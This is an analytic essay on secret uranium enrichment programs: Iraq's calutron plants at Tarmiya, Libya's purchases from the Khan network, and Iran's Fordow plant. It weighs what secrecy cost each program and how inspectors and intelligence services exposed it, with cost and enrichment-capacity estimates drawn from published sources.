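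Feeding the calutrons low-enriched uranium instead of natural uranium could have raised each plant's yearly output to between 40 and 50 kg. Iraq asked Brazil for low-enriched uranium that was not under safeguards, but Brazil declined. Iraq also worked on a chemical enrichment process to make its own, but this had not reached the pilot stage by 1991.

Iraq planned Ash Sharqat as a second plant that would replace Tarmiya if an enemy destroyed it and would otherwise double production. Iraq originally wanted to equip both plants at about the same time, but decided to finish Tarmiya first because the program lacked trained staff and the remote Ash Sharqat site had too little housing. The second plant was mainly protection against attack, though its isolation and all-Iraqi workforce also made foreigners less likely to hear of it.

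### How much Iraq spent, and how much of that was for secrecy

Published estimates of the program's cost differ by up to a factor of ten. Albright says only that enrichment cost more than $1 billion. FAS estimates that the calutron plants cost $4 billion to $8 billion and notes that they were comparable in size to the Manhattan Project's. Davis and Kay estimate that equipment and personnel for the whole weapons program, including bomb design, cost $5 billion to $10 billion from 1981 to 1991.

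Davis and Kay's figure of $5 billion to $10 billion is an early estimate that may be too high. It comes from testimony Kay gave to the US Senate in October 1991, three months after Iraq admitted to the calutrons. Iraq did not hand over most of its records until 1995. Davis and Kay also put Tarmiya alone at $2 billion to $3 billion. The Yugoslav building contract was worth about $110 million, and Iraq set aside another $55 million for chemical buildings and the power station. Machines, development and supporting factories must have cost much more than the buildings, but Davis and Kay give no breakdown that would explain the difference. The Office of Technology Assessment's minimum for a plant of this output is also far lower, at $200 million.

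The staff numbers have a similar problem. The Iraq Survey Group counted "several thousand" people in the program when it ended, far fewer than Davis and Kay's 27,000, which may include construction crews and workers at the factories that made parts. Albright judged that the program probably had only a few hundred key experts.

Some of the program's difficulties clearly came from secrecy. Tarmiya needed almost 1,500 high-voltage power supplies, which few companies made. Iraqi officials feared that large orders would alert foreign governments, so Iraq bought about 40 and learned to copy them, according to Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks. The components were neither expensive nor hard to find, so copying the power supplies probably added more delay than expense. Iraq also settled for a lower grade of graphite to avoid needing export permits. It told the Yugoslav builders that Tarmiya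 would make heavy military equipment, and at first its nuclear engineers dealt with them only through an intermediary, which proved inefficient.

Other delays and expenses had several causes. Iraq spent years learning to make the iron for its magnets, and its foundry did not produce iron of the right quality until June 1990. Domestic production reduced the number of foreign orders that could reveal the program, but it also served the policy of self-reliance that Iraq had adopted after the Osirak strike. Bad management also wasted money.

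Hiding Tarmiya also made it harder to protect. The site lay inside a military exclusion zone but had no air defenses or rows of fences, presumably because these would have marked it as important. As a result, it had no way to stop the bombers when they came.

### The centrifuge program accepted foreign help

Jafar's organization avoided foreign assistance because it thought the risk of exposure outweighed the technical benefits, according to FAS. A rival group sought foreign help. It had worked on gaseous diffusion with little success before splitting off in August 1987 and moving to Rashdiya, on the edge of Baghdad. There it turned to centrifuges and reported to Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, whose contacts with German arms suppliers led it to German centrifuge experts.

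In August 1988 two of these experts came to Baghdad with secret drawings. Over the next two years, German specialists supplied technical reports, components and practical advice, and European firms made parts that Iraq could not make. The group had started with an outdated centrifuge that never enriched any uranium. By 1990 it had several reliable designs of a better type. Albright considers the German help essential to the group's shift from slow to steady progress.

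However, foreign help attracted attention. A German company trained about 20 Iraqis in 1989 without knowing their real purpose, but cancelled the next round of courses as the West German government grew suspicious. Tighter export controls kept Iraq from getting all the parts it wanted for its first 50 machines. The Iraq Survey Group notes that outsiders knew of the centrifuge program before 1991, but had not found its headquarters at Rashdiya, which was not targeted in the war and survived. They had not identified the much larger calutron program.

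The contrast suggests that refusing foreign experts helped Iraq keep the calutrons secret and may have delayed its program by years. The evidence is limited, though, because the two methods differ so much. Calutron designers could learn much from published reports, while centrifuge designers needed people who knew the classified details. Iraq had also built only a few test centrifuges, not a plant. It told inspectors that it planned to start up 1,000 centrifuges in 1994, but the schedule reported by the Wisconsin Project had only 500 running in early 1996.

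### The crash program of 1990

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it had not made any bomb material. Within weeks its leaders ordered scientists to extract the HEU from the fuel of the two research reactors at Tuwaitha, enrich part of it further and build one weapon within six months. Iraq had bought the fuel openly from France and the Soviet Union, and it was under IAEA safeguards. The fuel contained about 41 kg of U-235, some of it in used fuel that was harder to process.

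By December 1990, Iraq had installed a chemical plant that it expected to yield 26 kg of HEU in two to three months, according to the Wisconsin Project. It also needed a cascade of 50 centrifuges, but IAEA investigators later found no sign of practical progress on it. The bombing stopped the work in January 1991. Albright thinks Iraq could have finished a crude device in the second half of 1991 at the earliest. Iraqi scientists told the IAEA that they could not have assembled one before the end of 1992.

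After nine years of secret enrichment, Iraq's fastest route to a bomb was fuel it had bought legally and declared. Iraq could not have hidden its use for long, because IAEA inspectors checked the fuel twice a year and would have found it missing.

### How inspectors found the calutrons

Western governments knew before the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq wanted nuclear weapons, but not how it was trying to make the material for them. Davis and Kay call it a major error that intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts all overlooked calutrons as a route to a bomb. The experts thought of the machines as they had been in the 1940s and did not consider how modern electronics could improve them. American support for Iraq in its war with Iran may also have made governments less curious.

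The experimental calutrons at Tuwaitha stood on the same site as the reactors that IAEA inspectors visited. But the inspectors entered only the declared areas, which took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), whose author had worked on the agency's Iraq team.

The conduct of the air war makes it unlikely that Western intelligence knew about the calutrons and kept quiet, as Erkman and colleagues argue it must have. Military planners listed Tarmiya as a possible centrifuge or missile plant, and the first attack on it was a few rockets from an aircraft diverted from another mission. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hurrying to remove equipment. Heavy bombers destroyed Tarmiya and the identical buildings at Ash Sharqat only after that. Planners who knew what Tarmiya was would probably have hit it hard from the start.

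The ceasefire terms required Iraq to declare all its nuclear work, but its April 1991 declaration left out both calutron plants, as a report quoted by FAS shows. The first inspection team arrived in mid-May and found stripped buildings, burned records and rubble spread to hide what had been there. At Tarmiya, the team noticed an electricity supply far too large for the transformer factory Iraq claimed to have, but could not say what it was for.

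The explanation came from a man who fled Iraq while the first inspection team was there and said he had been an electrical engineer on a huge calutron project. Manhattan Project veterans then studied the team's photographs of Tarmiya, and the power supply and building layout began to make sense. Reconnaissance photographs also showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the inspectors had left. The discs turned out to be parts of calutron magnets.

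The second team went looking for them. On 23 June Iraqi soldiers kept the inspectors out of a military base where they could see boxed equipment through the fence. When the inspectors got in three days later, the base was empty. On 28 June they arrived unannounced at another base. Guards again refused them entry but let some inspectors climb a water tower, from which they saw about a hundred trucks leaving by the back. Other inspectors drove around the base, caught up with the convoy and photographed the magnets while Iraqi security men fired at them.

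Inspectors also found particles of enriched uranium in swabs from Iraqi sites. On 7 July, under threat of tougher sanctions, Iraq admitted to the calutrons and two other enrichment methods. It also declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported to the IAEA.

Iraq still held back a great deal, including the crash program, which became known only after Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq then blamed him for withholding the information, according to the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions 687, 707 and 715* (1995), and handed over more than half a million pages of documents.

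These events led to the reforms that produced the Additional Protocol, and they changed how inspectors worked. Before the war, the IAEA's directors had refused on principle to work with intelligence agencies. In Iraq, the inspectors chose sites from lists based partly on agents' reports and satellite images. As far as Davis and Kay knew, the visit of 28 June was the first on-site inspection anywhere with no notice. Particle sampling later became a routine part of safeguards.

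### Was Iraq 18 to 30 months from a bomb's worth of material?

Early estimates put Iraq close to a bomb. In July 1991 the Los Angeles Times opinion article *If Iraq Can Go Nuclear, Any Third-Rate Power Can* reported that knowledgeable people expected Iraq would have tested one by the end of that year. A year later Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material for one weapon, which would have been between July 1992 and July 1993 if counted from the start of the bombing.

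Albright's later reconstruction gives similar dates, but only as the earliest possible ones. If all the machines had worked as designed, Tarmiya could have produced its first 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium in the first half of 1992 from low-enriched uranium, or in mid-1993 from natural uranium. Given the machines' actual performance, he thinks both dates would probably have been at least a year or two later.

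The early estimates were too optimistic about the machines, partly because of a misunderstanding. Iraqi engineers told inspectors what share of the time their machines were "available", which the inspectors took to mean running at full performance. Albright found that it meant the share of each run in which a machine was collecting any uranium at all. Jafar had also led the inspectors to believe that he had solved problems that he had not. Davis and Kay were impressed by the quality of the engineering, but they acknowledged that nobody knew whether Iraq could have brought all 70 of Tarmiya's first-stage machines up to standard.

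Even with the material, Iraq would still have had to build a weapon. In April 1992, bomb designers from the United States, Britain, France and Russia reviewed the captured documents for the IAEA and reportedly concluded that bottlenecks could have delayed a working bomb by at least three years.

The range of 18 to 30 months is therefore a best case for Iraq, which would more likely have produced its first bomb's worth of material from natural uranium in 1994 or 1995. Iraq could have shortened the wait by using the 1.8 tonnes of Italian low-enriched uranium it already held, and a 1987 planning study appears to have assumed that it would. But that uranium was under safeguards too, so taking it would have risked alerting the IAEA well before the first weapon was ready.

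## What did Libya get for its money from the Khan network?

Iraq tried to build most of its enrichment equipment itself. Libya had much less industry, so it tried to buy a complete centrifuge plant from the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who had set up uranium enrichment in Pakistan. Libya bought from the network on and off from about 1990 until it gave up its weapons program in December 2003, but it did not enrich any uranium in that time.

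### How the network did business

Khan worked in the 1970s for Urenco, a European enrichment company. In the 1980s he used stolen designs and European suppliers to build Pakistan's plant, and he later used the same contacts to sell the technology to other governments, including Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* traces one of Libya's orders from the broker to the factory.

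The broker was Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who managed Khan's dealings with Libya. At a dinner there in late 1999, he asked Gerhard Wisser, who ran an engineering consultancy near Johannesburg, whether his firm could make "certain pipe work systems". It could not, so Tahir offered him a $1 million commission to find a firm that could. Wisser brought in Johan Meyer, who owned an engineering works called Tradefin and had worked in South Africa's enrichment program. Tahir refused to meet Meyer and told Wisser to pass on payment requests by telephone. Meyer later admitted knowing that the equipment was for a nuclear plant, but his lawyer said he never knew which country had ordered it.

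Over three years Tradefin built a two-story steel system of pipes, pumps and valves to feed uranium gas through 1,000 centrifuges. It stood in an open part of the factory, where any visitor could see it.

From late 2001, a factory outside Kuala Lumpur made centrifuge components. Two Turkish firms supplied 6,992 motors and about 20,000 magnets, according to *Libya Nuclear Chronology* (2011), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit. The motors and magnets went to Dubai, then Pakistan, then Libya. The IAEA's closing report on the case, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab* (2008), names 13 countries where the network had components and equipment made or shipped.

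Because Tahir divided the work in this way, most suppliers saw only a small part of the project. He and Khan had to make sure themselves that all the parts existed and fitted together, and they did not always succeed. The rotor, the fast-spinning tube inside a centrifuge, does the separating. Tahir planned to have the rotors made in South Africa, and a Dubai company sent Tradefin a special lathe for the job in late 2000. But Tradefin could not get the right steel, and the lathe sat unused for months. It went back to Dubai in December 2001 and eventually turned up in Libya.

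### What Libya ordered

Libya began looking for a quick way to get a bomb soon after Muammar Qadhafi took power in 1969. NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview* mentions a reported attempt to buy finished weapons from China in 1970. In 1973 Libya tried to buy 20 calutrons from a French company, but the French government blocked the sale. Between 1978 and 1981 Libya imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate from Niger. A foreign expert, reportedly a former employee of a German firm, worked on centrifuges in Libya from the early 1980s until 1992 without producing a working one.

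Khan made his first offer in January 1984. The Libyan official who met him turned it down because the work needed more scientists and industry than Libya had. Talks resumed in 1989 and led to an agreement by January 1991 on the L-1, the older of two Pakistani centrifuge types. Libya received drawings and some components but no complete machine. Its officials thought the information was worth less than they had paid. They also told the IAEA that the United Nations embargo of 1992 had stopped them carrying out the deal, which left much of the equipment in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists later said they had received some of that equipment.

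Libya left these early dealings out of the history it gave inspectors in 2003. It corrected its account after the IAEA learned of them from members of the network, according to Crail's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*. Crail adds that the omissions did not suggest Libya had tried to keep a weapons capability.

In 1995 Libya went back to the same seller. Two years later it received 20 assembled L-1 centrifuges and most of the parts for 200 more, but no rotors or magnets for those 200. It first ran a single machine successfully in October 2000. By then two samples of the more advanced L-2 had arrived, and Libya ordered 5,000 of them, then raised the order to 10,000 with all the supporting equipment. The network also delivered uranium hexafluoride, the gas centrifuges need, and in late 2001 or early 2002 it supplied drawings and notes for a nuclear weapon. American analysts believed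 these included a Chinese design from the 1960s.

The table compares what Libya sought with what it had by the end of 2003. The conversion plant, which was meant to turn ore concentrate into other uranium compounds, came from a Japanese company through a different intermediary.

| | Ordered or discussed | Position at the end of 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| L-1 centrifuges | 20 complete, parts for 200 more | A few tests of single machines, no uranium used |
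| L-2 centrifuges | 10,000 | 2 complete samples, and many boxed parts without rotors |
| Uranium hexafluoride | 20 tonnes | About 2 tonnes |
| Piping system | One, for the L-2 plant | Finished in South Africa, never shipped |
| Conversion plant | One, able to make uranium hexafluoride | Delivered without that capability, never run with uranium |
| Weapon design | Drawings and notes | Received, not evaluated |

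Libya had begun to link L-1 centrifuges into three groups, or cascades, of 9, 19 and 64 machines when it decided in April 2002 to move the equipment to another site. NTI's overview reports that the smallest cascade was complete by then, while the IAEA concluded that none was. Libya had not built an industrial plant to hold the 10,000 machines it had ordered.

### How much uranium gas did Libya have?

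The uranium hexafluoride arrived in two small cylinders in September 2000 and a large one in February 2001. Laboratory results in the August edition of the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab* (2004) show that the large cylinder and one of the small ones held natural uranium. The other small one held depleted uranium, which contains even less U-235. These results contradict an early claim by American and British intelligence officials, who told Malaysian police that Pakistan had shipped "enriched" uranium hexafluoride to Libya (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Says Libya Implementing WMD Pledge*). Some reports trace the gas to Pakistan and others to North Korea, but the IAEA could not match it to any known source.

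NTI's overview also states that the gas, once enriched, could have produced one weapon. That estimate looks too high. Libya received two tonnes of natural uranium hexafluoride, which contain less than 10 kg of U-235, and an enrichment plant cannot recover all of it. The IAEA's significant quantity is 25 kg. The 20 tonnes that Libya originally discussed would have been enough for a bomb.

Libya owned about 1,600 tonnes of uranium, enough for many weapons, but could not turn it into the gas that centrifuges use. Even with a finished centrifuge plant, it would have had to keep buying the gas from the network or find another supplier.

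### What Libya paid

Qadhafi's son Saif told the *Sunday Times* that Libya had spent roughly $40 million on its nuclear program. NTI's *Libya Nuclear Facilities* reports both this figure and a claim by Western officials that Libya paid Pakistani scientists as much as $100 million for technical help over several years from the late 1990s. The *Los Angeles Times* also reports $100 million, but as the price of all the technology the network sold Libya over ten years, including the weapon design.

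The first figure supposedly covers the whole program, yet it is less than half of what others thought Libya paid the network alone. Saif Qadhafi had reason to make the program sound small. Libya gave the IAEA detailed records of its payments, but the agency's reports include no total, so outsiders cannot confirm either figure. The higher figure seems more plausible for an order of 10,000 machines, even one the network only partly filled.

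The Tradefin piping system gives a rough check on these totals. A South African official valued it at about $33 million. If Libya paid close to that, Saif Qadhafi's total would have left only $7 million for the centrifuges, the uranium, the weapon design and everything else since the 1970s. However, the official was estimating what the equipment was worth, and Tradefin seems to have received far less. Wisser said that when Meyer complained Tradefin was still owed about 15% of its fee, he gave Meyer around $150,000 of his own money. If that covered the debt, the whole fee was about $1 million, no more than Wisser earned for the introduction. The network also paid for some of Meyer's instruments and materials, so the system cost more than the fee, but nobody has published the price Libya paid for it.

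The known commissions were small compared with the total. Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer who admitted in court to helping the network supply Libya, received about $4.7 million. That and Wisser's $1 million add up to less than 6% of $100 million. How much Khan and Tahir kept is unknown.

If everything had arrived and worked, $100 million would have been a reasonable price. That is the low end of the Office of Technology Assessment's cost range for a large centrifuge plant and far less than Iraq spent on enrichment.

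### What secret buying cost beyond the price

Much of what Libya paid for was incomplete. The L-2 parts began arriving in quantity in December 2002, but none were rotating parts, so Libya could not complete a single centrifuge with them. In January 2004 inspectors found the parts still in unopened boxes, according to the May edition of the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab* (2004). The conversion plant came without assembly or operating instructions.

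A customer who buys in secret cannot sue the seller or complain in public. Some of the centrifuge parts that Libya ordered were missing when inspectors took inventory. According to the Arms Control Association, an American State Department official said in June 2004 that Khan's suppliers might have cheated Libya, someone might have sent the parts back, or a third party might have them. Libya had returned to Khan in 1995 after a disappointing earlier deal, which suggests that it had no better supplier. Buyers of smuggled AI chips may be in a similar position.

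Libya also gained little skill. Foreign experts in Africa, Asia and Europe trained its staff in welding, gas handling, quality control and other supporting work, but Libya said they got no practical training in assembling or operating centrifuges. It told inspectors that it had nobody able to evaluate the weapon design and would have had to ask the supplier for help. The IAEA was surprised that Libya had not even checked whether the documents were credible, given how much effort it was putting into enrichment. Iraq's centrifuge group, which worked directly with German specialists, learned more. Within about three years it had a prototype that could enrich uranium, though it never got beyond testing single machines.

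Hiding the work inside Libya caused further disruption. Libya assembled the conversion plant in one suburb of Tripoli, tested it without uranium in early 2002, and then moved it to another suburb for "security and secrecy". It moved the centrifuge equipment at about the same time, before finishing the cascades. The moves may have been partly for protection, but secrecy was clearly one of the reasons.

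Secrecy was not the only cause of the failure. Libyan officials had judged in 1984 that the country was not ready for such a project. The conversion plant began to arrive in 1986, and Libya left most of it in storage until 1998, a delay that no supplier caused. Libya could hardly have bought openly either, since France had refused to sell the calutrons and a Belgian firm had turned down a conversion plant. An open buyer could have insisted on complete deliveries and proper training, but no legal seller would have supplied Libya with a weapons plant. The markup and the missing parts therefore resulted from evading export controls as well as from secrecy. The repeated moves inside Libya are better evidence that concealment itself added to the expense, though nobody has estimated what they cost.

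### How intelligence services exposed the network

American intelligence had help from inside the network. The Tinners, a family of Swiss engineers who supplied the network with equipment, also took part in a secret operation to send damaged goods to Libya and Iran, according to NTI's chronology. In 2008 the Swiss president confirmed that his government had destroyed files on the family. Swiss officials said the United States had urged them to do so because the files could have linked the Tinners to the CIA. Without those files, it is hard to say how much damage the operation did. Libya never unpacked the L-2 parts, so it might not have noticed if they had been sabotaged.

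In October 2003 an American satellite tracked a German-registered freighter, the *BBC China*, as it left the Suez Canal for the Mediterranean. American intelligence knew that the ship was carrying sensitive cargo to Libya. At American request, the Italian authorities diverted it to the port of Taranto and removed five containers. The containers held thousands of centrifuge parts in wooden crates with the Malaysian factory's stamp. The searchers missed a sixth container, which reached Libya in March 2004. Libya had renounced the program by then and reported the container to the IAEA.

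The American and British governments kept the seizure quiet for weeks while they learned more. In November Malaysian police detained Tahir on information from the CIA and MI6. He described the network's connections in Spain, Turkey, Switzerland, Germany and Dubai but did not mention South Africa. American investigators found the South African branch through the lathe, which they discovered in Libya along with shipping records.

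South African police first made inquiries in December 2003 but found evidence only that Tradefin had imported the lathe and sent it back. Wisser got scared and told Meyer to melt down the piping system and burn the drawings. Meyer, whose lawyer said he regarded the system as "a work of art", refused. When police raided the factory on 1 September 2004, they found the system packed in 11 shipping containers beside five trunks of documents. Tahir had kept his suppliers apart well enough that one of them remained hidden for almost 11 months after the seizure.

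The IAEA had safeguards on Libya's Soviet-built research reactor at Tajura throughout these years but did not uncover the weapons program. Libya extracted a very small amount of plutonium at Tajura without reporting it, and spread its centrifuge work among workshops and warehouses elsewhere. It was not building a large plant, so there was little to see in satellite images. Its purchases were much easier to detect because they involved dozens of people and companies abroad that Libya did not control.

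### Why Libya gave up

Qadhafi announced on 19 December 2003 that Libya would abandon its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. American and British officials then worked with the IAEA to remove the equipment, and by early March 2004 all the centrifuges and their parts were on their way to the United States.

Observers disagree about what persuaded Qadhafi to give up the program. The Los Angeles Times credits the *BBC China* seizure with helping to change his mind. Some American officials thought he feared the same fate as Iraq, which the United States had invaded in March 2003. NTI's overview lists both explanations, along with economic sanctions, the program's slow progress and high cost, and Qadhafi's wish to end Libya's isolation.

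The seizure cannot have started Libya's move toward disarmament. Libya had reportedly held secret talks with the United States about its weapons and about terrorism as early as 1999. In March 2003, seven months before the seizure and only days before the invasion of Iraq, Qadhafi's envoys told the American and British governments that he was willing to dismantle the programs. Fear of an attack may have affected the timing, but the earlier contacts show that he wanted a settlement before an invasion was likely.

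Qadhafi wanted a deal because of sanctions, which had reduced Libya's oil exports for years and kept it from normal trade. In August 2003 Libya accepted responsibility for the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and the UN Security Council then voted to end UN sanctions. American restrictions remained, and Washington said Libya still had to answer questions about its weapons. Qadhafi apparently saw disarmament as an exchange, and in 2009 he complained that "we have not been rewarded by the world".

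Libya's conduct during the talks suggests that the seizure influenced its decision to disarm. It kept buying centrifuge parts for months after offering to disarm, either to improve its bargaining position or to keep the program if the talks failed. It reportedly let American and British officials visit ten secret sites only after the seizure. Most likely, sanctions and isolation brought Qadhafi to the negotiations, the Iraq war made them more urgent, and the loss of the cargo convinced him that he could not keep buying parts while he negotiated.

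The poor state of the program made the decision easier. In 2006 and 2009, Qadhafi claimed that Libya had been close to making a bomb. American officials dismissed the first claim, saying that Libya had enough uranium but not the expertise, and the IAEA's findings support their assessment.

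## What did Iran gain and lose by putting the Fordow plant under a mountain?

Iran bought centrifuge technology from the same network as Libya, but it learned to build the machines and run thousands of them. Its main enrichment plant, at Natanz in central Iran, became public knowledge in 2002. Fordow is a much smaller plant that Iran dug into a mountain near Qom and kept secret until September 2009. It enriched no uranium while it was secret, and it became one of the most valuable sites in the Iranian program only after it was exposed. It remained so until American bombers struck it in June 2025.

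### The Al Ghadir project

Fordow began as a military project called Al Ghadir. It belonged to the Amad Plan, Iran's effort in the early 2000s to make five nuclear weapons that missiles could carry. Outsiders learned of the connection only after Israel seized an archive of Iranian nuclear documents in 2018. In *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir*, Albright, Pabian and Stricker matched a photograph from the archive to the plant's support buildings near Qom and dated the photograph to 2004 or earlier. They published their findings in 2019 through the Institute for Science and International Security, which Albright heads.

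Under the plan, Iran's civilian atomic energy organization would enrich uranium to about 3%, and the Defense Ministry would then enrich it to over 90% at Al Ghadir. Starting from 3% instead of natural uranium roughly triples the amount of weapon-grade uranium a plant can make in a year. One document in the archive gives the plant's expected output as enough for at least one or two weapons a year.

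A table from about 2002 gives March 2004 as the completion date for the military centrifuge project, but Iran had installed no centrifuges when IAEA inspectors first visited in October 2009. Iran cut back its weapons program, the Amad Plan, in 2003, and the military later handed the site to the atomic energy organization. Work resumed in 2006, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009), published by the Wisconsin Project. The archive contains nothing about the plant after 2003, but the pause most likely came from that cutback, so it is weak evidence that secrecy itself slowed construction.

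### Two accounts of the same tunnels

Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 21 September 2009. Four days later, the American, French and British leaders revealed it publicly. Iran had apparently learned that Western agencies knew about the site, according to *Built inside a mountain and hardened against bunker-busting bombs*, a 2025 CNN report by Cotovio and Lendon.

Iran said it had taken over existing tunnels on a Revolutionary Guard base and started building the plant only in 2007. In an October 2009 letter to the IAEA, it said it had built underground because of "threats of military attacks against Iran" and that Fordow would be a backup if someone bombed Natanz.

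Satellite images contradict the date. Public images from 2004 show two square white structures where the tunnel entrances now are, and the IAEA has others that show construction as early as 2002. The agency reported in November 2009 that work had started between 2002 and 2004. It established this about eight years before Israel, Iran's main enemy, seized the archive, so the early start date does not depend on whether the archive is authentic. An Iranian deputy foreign minister called the Israeli claims "childish", but the American secretary of state considered the documents authentic, and Albright argues that nobody could forge hundreds of thousands of pages.

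The evidence about the plant's purpose in 2009 is weaker. Iran had declared that Fordow would enrich uranium to less than 5%. The piping in one of the two centrifuge halls matched that declaration, but in the other hall workers were tearing out the piping and cutting away rock to enlarge a room. They told the inspectors that they had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed bigger equipment. Two weeks later all the piping in that hall was gone. Several inspectors, some of them centrifuge specialists, suspected that Iran had designed the hall to make weapon-grade uranium and was hurrying to convert it.

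Albright and colleagues find this reading the most convincing, but acknowledge that not everyone accepts it and that some evidence contradicts it. The documents establish what Iran planned before 2004, but the only evidence for the next five years is a half-dismantled hall and an explanation few specialists believed.

### When did Iran have to declare Fordow?

The dispute about dates was also a legal dispute over which version of Code 3.1, the rule on reporting new plants, applied to Iran. The original version required a state to report a plant no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The modified version, from 1992, required a state to report a plant once it decided to build it. Iran accepted the modified version in 2003 but announced in March 2007 that it was going back to the original. The IAEA held that a state could not do this on its own.

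Iran's declaration was years late under the modified rule but probably in time under the original one. The plant had no centrifuges, and American intelligence did not expect enrichment there before 2010.

Iran's claim that it began Fordow in 2007 therefore helped its case, because on its reading the original rule applied to decisions taken after March of that year. Evidence of construction in 2006 undercuts this defense. Iran still accepted the modified rule then, so it had broken the rule by its own interpretation as well as the IAEA's. The UN Security Council had also ordered Iran to suspend all enrichment-related work, and Iran Watch counts the construction as a violation of that order.

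Iran later returned to the modified rule, then stopped applying it again in February 2021. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) calls Iran the only country with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that does not follow the rule.

### How long would Fordow need to fuel one bomb?

Iran said Fordow would hold about 3,000 centrifuges. It had planned roughly 50,000 for Natanz and had installed 8,300 there by September 2009. Everyone accepted the figure of 3,000, but estimates of how long those centrifuges would take to produce each bomb's worth of uranium ranged from a few weeks to four years.

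Iran Watch's *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* (2009) assumed that one bomb takes 16 kg of HEU. Producing that much takes about 3,200 SWU from natural uranium, but only about 840 SWU from uranium already enriched to 3.5%. Each centrifuge at Natanz was then producing about 0.5 SWU a year, so 3,000 of them at Fordow would produce about 1,500 SWU a year. Fordow would therefore need about two years to make enough HEU for a bomb from natural uranium, or about seven months from 3.5% enriched uranium.

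*Calculating the Capacity of Fordow*, Barzashka's paper for the Federation of American Scientists, uses IAEA data to calculate a lower output for the machines, 0.44 SWU a year each. It also uses the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg of U-235 instead of 16 kg of HEU. Barzashka argues that a bomb needing less material also needs a more sophisticated design, which takes longer and almost certainly requires a test that others would detect. The last row of the table applies Iran Watch's method to her two figures.

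| Assumption | Output per machine a year | From natural uranium | From low-enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Watch, rate achieved at Natanz | 0.5 SWU | About 2 years | About 7 months |
| Iran Watch, twice that rate | 1 SWU | About 13 months | 3 to 4 months |
| Iran Watch, estimated design capacity | 2 SWU | About 6 months | About 7 weeks |
| Barzashka's figures, same method | 0.44 SWU | About 4 years | About 13 months |

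Albright's institute put Fordow's possible output at up to twice what the Federation of American Scientists had calculated.

The American government estimated Fordow's capacity at one or two weapons a year. To reach that from natural uranium, Iran's centrifuges would have had to perform two to four times as well as they did at Natanz. Starting from low-enriched uranium, the existing centrifuges could produce enough for one weapon a year on most assumptions, and nearly enough for two on Iran Watch's. The archive later showed that Iran had planned to start from low-enriched uranium.

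### Was the plant too small to be useful?

In November 2009 Barzashka and her colleague Ivan Oelrich argued that Fordow by itself suited neither a commercial nor a military program. By the enrichment industry's usual figures, a large power reactor needs about 100,000 SWU a year, which Barzashka estimated Fordow would have taken 75 years to produce. They thought the plant was too slow for making weapons and too small to replace Natanz after an attack or to discourage one. They concluded that Fordow was probably one of several such plants.

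A week later Iran announced that it would build ten more enrichment plants. Barzashka's *The Revelation of Fordow+10*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, reports that an official at Albright's institute said taking this seriously was "akin to believing in the tooth fairy". Barzashka thought the plan followed logically from Fordow's small capacity. But by June 2026 Iran had declared only one enrichment plant besides Fordow and the two at Natanz, so the skeptics were closer on the number.

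The archive suggests that Fordow was also small because Iran designed it as the second half of a larger system. A plant that only does the final enrichment for one or two bombs a year does not need 50,000 centrifuges. The difference in size between Fordow and Natanz is therefore a poor measure of the output Iran gave up for secrecy. Natanz was supposed to supply power reactors, and even an open weapons program might have built a finishing plant about the size of Fordow.

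The design had a weakness, however, because inspectors were watching the low-enriched uranium at Natanz and Iran could not have moved it to a secret plant for long without their noticing. Iran would have needed either another hidden plant to make the feed or enough time to finish a bomb's worth of material before other governments could react. Iran Watch considered the second option realistic if the machines were fast enough, but at seven months per bomb they were too slow. Barzashka and Oelrich were thus right about how Fordow would have worked in 2009, though perhaps wrong about why Iran had made it that size.

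### Why Fordow became more useful after its exposure

When Fordow was exposed, Iran lost the chance to make weapon-grade uranium there in secret. It also lost diplomatic support. Russia joined in the criticism, China expressed concern, and the IAEA began asking whether Iran was hiding other plants. Iran had to rework the centrifuge halls and admit inspectors, but it kept the plant. Albright and colleagues suggest that Iran had prepared for discovery, because a site belonging to the civilian atomic energy organization would be easier to defend as peaceful.

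The 2015 nuclear deal limited Fordow without closing it. Iran agreed to remove two-thirds of the centrifuges and all the nuclear material, stop enriching uranium there, and turn the site into a research center. Some of the remaining machines separated stable isotopes in a project with Russia. American and allied negotiators had failed to persuade Iran to give up the plant, even though, in the view of Albright and colleagues, it had no credible civilian purpose.

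President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, and Iran began enriching uranium at Fordow again the following year, according to The National's *Fordow*. Iran later added a more advanced centrifuge, the IR-6. The IAEA confirmed that one group of 166 of these machines had started enriching uranium to 20%, according to a summary by International Crisis Group.

Inspectors then discovered that Iran had changed how it produced highly enriched uranium at Fordow without telling them first. According to International Crisis Group, the IAEA said this was inconsistent with Iran's obligations and increased its inspections. The head of Iran's atomic energy organization replied that the inspector had made a mistake. Whoever was right, the inspectors noticed the change because they were regularly inside the plant.

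By May 2025 Fordow held 2,700 centrifuges and was making uranium enriched to 60%, which has already had most of the separative work needed to make it weapon-grade. Albright's institute calculated that Fordow could convert Iran's whole stock of 60% uranium into 233 kg of weapon-grade material in three weeks, enough for nine weapons. In 2009 Iran Watch had calculated that, at the rate Iran's machines then achieved, Fordow would need about seven months to make enough for one. The time fell because Iran now had better machines and, above all, a large stock of enriched uranium that it had produced openly, not because the plant was under a mountain.

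### The strike of June 2025

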